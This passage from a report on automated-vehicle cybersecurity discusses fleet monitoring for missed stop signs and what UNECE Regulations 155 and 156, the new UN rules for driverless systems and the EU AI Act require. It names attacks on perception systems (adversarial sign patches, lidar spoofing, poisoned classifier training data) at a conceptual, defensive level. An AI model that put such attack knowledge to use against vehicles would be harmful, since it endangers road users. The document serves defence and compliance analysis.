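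The cars can provide better evidence if each one reports when it passes a mapped stop sign without detecting it. If this normally happens on one pass in 1,000, and misses are independent, the chance of three misses in 20 passes at a particular sign is about one in 900,000. A fleet monitoring 100,000 signs would have a false alarm about once in every ten rounds of 20 passes per sign. Real misses are less independent, because a low sun or an overgrown hedge affects every car that passes, so a person would still have to check the images.

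This method detects a pattern only after cars have missed the sign, and it doesn't work where the map is incomplete. It is much less useful against laser spoofing, because an attacker with a portable device can leave before the second car arrives. To detect spoofing, the maker could look for obstacles that lidar detects but cameras don't. To detect poisoned data, it could keep a fingerprint of every dataset version, which would reveal later changes but not images altered before they arrived.

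### What UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 require

UNECE's Regulation No. 155 makes monitoring a condition of vehicle approval. The maker needs a certified cyber security management system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The system has to keep the risk assessment current, cover vehicles already on the road, and be able to use vehicle data and logs to detect attacks. At least once a year, the maker must report what its monitoring found and confirm that its mitigations still work. If the report or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

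The regulation requires the maker to mitigate threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe" but sets no number of days. UNECE defines a mitigation as a measure that reduces risk, so a partial measure such as retraining can count. Retaining a risk is harder under the regulation than under ISO/SAE 21434, because the maker must protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified and use proportionate mitigations. A maker that wants to retain a risk with a value of 5 would have to persuade the authority that doing nothing more is proportionate.

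Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every maker must consider. It mentions sensors but not machine-learning models or training data. The closest entries for the running examples are:

| Attack | Closest entry | Mitigation listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| False laser returns | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Patch on a stop sign | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access |
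| Poisoned sign classifier | Software manipulated before the update process | Secure update procedures |

These mitigations would do little, because altering a sign requires no access to the car and a secure update would deliver a poisoned model intact. However, when a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the maker must find another appropriate one. For manipulated data, the annex suggests comparing different sources of information, as a map check does.

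It is unclear whether a printed pattern counts as a cyber threat under the regulation. A maker could argue that it doesn't, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". But an example in the annex supports treating it as one: a magnet that tampers with a gearbox sensor also changes what the sensor measures without altering the software. The magnet differs from the pattern in being on the car. Makers also have to consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the annex's list.

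Authorities test a sample of a vehicle maker's security measures and concentrate on risks that the maker assessed as high. They are therefore less likely to test the measures against an attack that the maker rated as low risk.

Regulation No. 156 covers software updates, and the Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089 as the closest standard. That standard covers the update process, not attacks on sensors or models. A maker that installs a retrained model must establish whether the update affects an approved system. Under Regulation No. 155, it must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can then accept the change or ask for further tests. New perception weights can plausibly affect that performance, so a maker that retrains every month should agree with the authority in advance on which changes to report.

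### New rules for automated driving

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two versions, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation isn't yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

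Much of the new framework concerns evidence about the whole vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the technical regulation requires a safety management system, virtual, track and road tests, a documented safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The regulation apparently adds little of its own on cybersecurity. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes cybersecurity as a responsibility over the vehicle's whole life, consistent with Regulations No. 155 and No. 156.

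For a stop sign with an adversarial patch, the most useful test may be how a careful human driver would respond. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would stop if the patched sign still looked like a stop sign. A car that drives through could therefore fall short of the standard even if nobody can show that the patch was a deliberate attack. The standard is less demanding when a bag covers the sign, because a careful driver might also miss it.

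The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples and data poisoning in its requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements don't apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components.

China and the United States haven't joined the agreement behind the UN Regulations, so neither Regulation No. 155 nor the new regulation binds them. Both countries belong to the separate agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, which members implement through their own law. AUTOCRYPT notes that they can do this through type approval or by letting makers certify their own vehicles. The United States uses self-certification, so makers there don't need an authority to approve their risk assessments before they sell a car.
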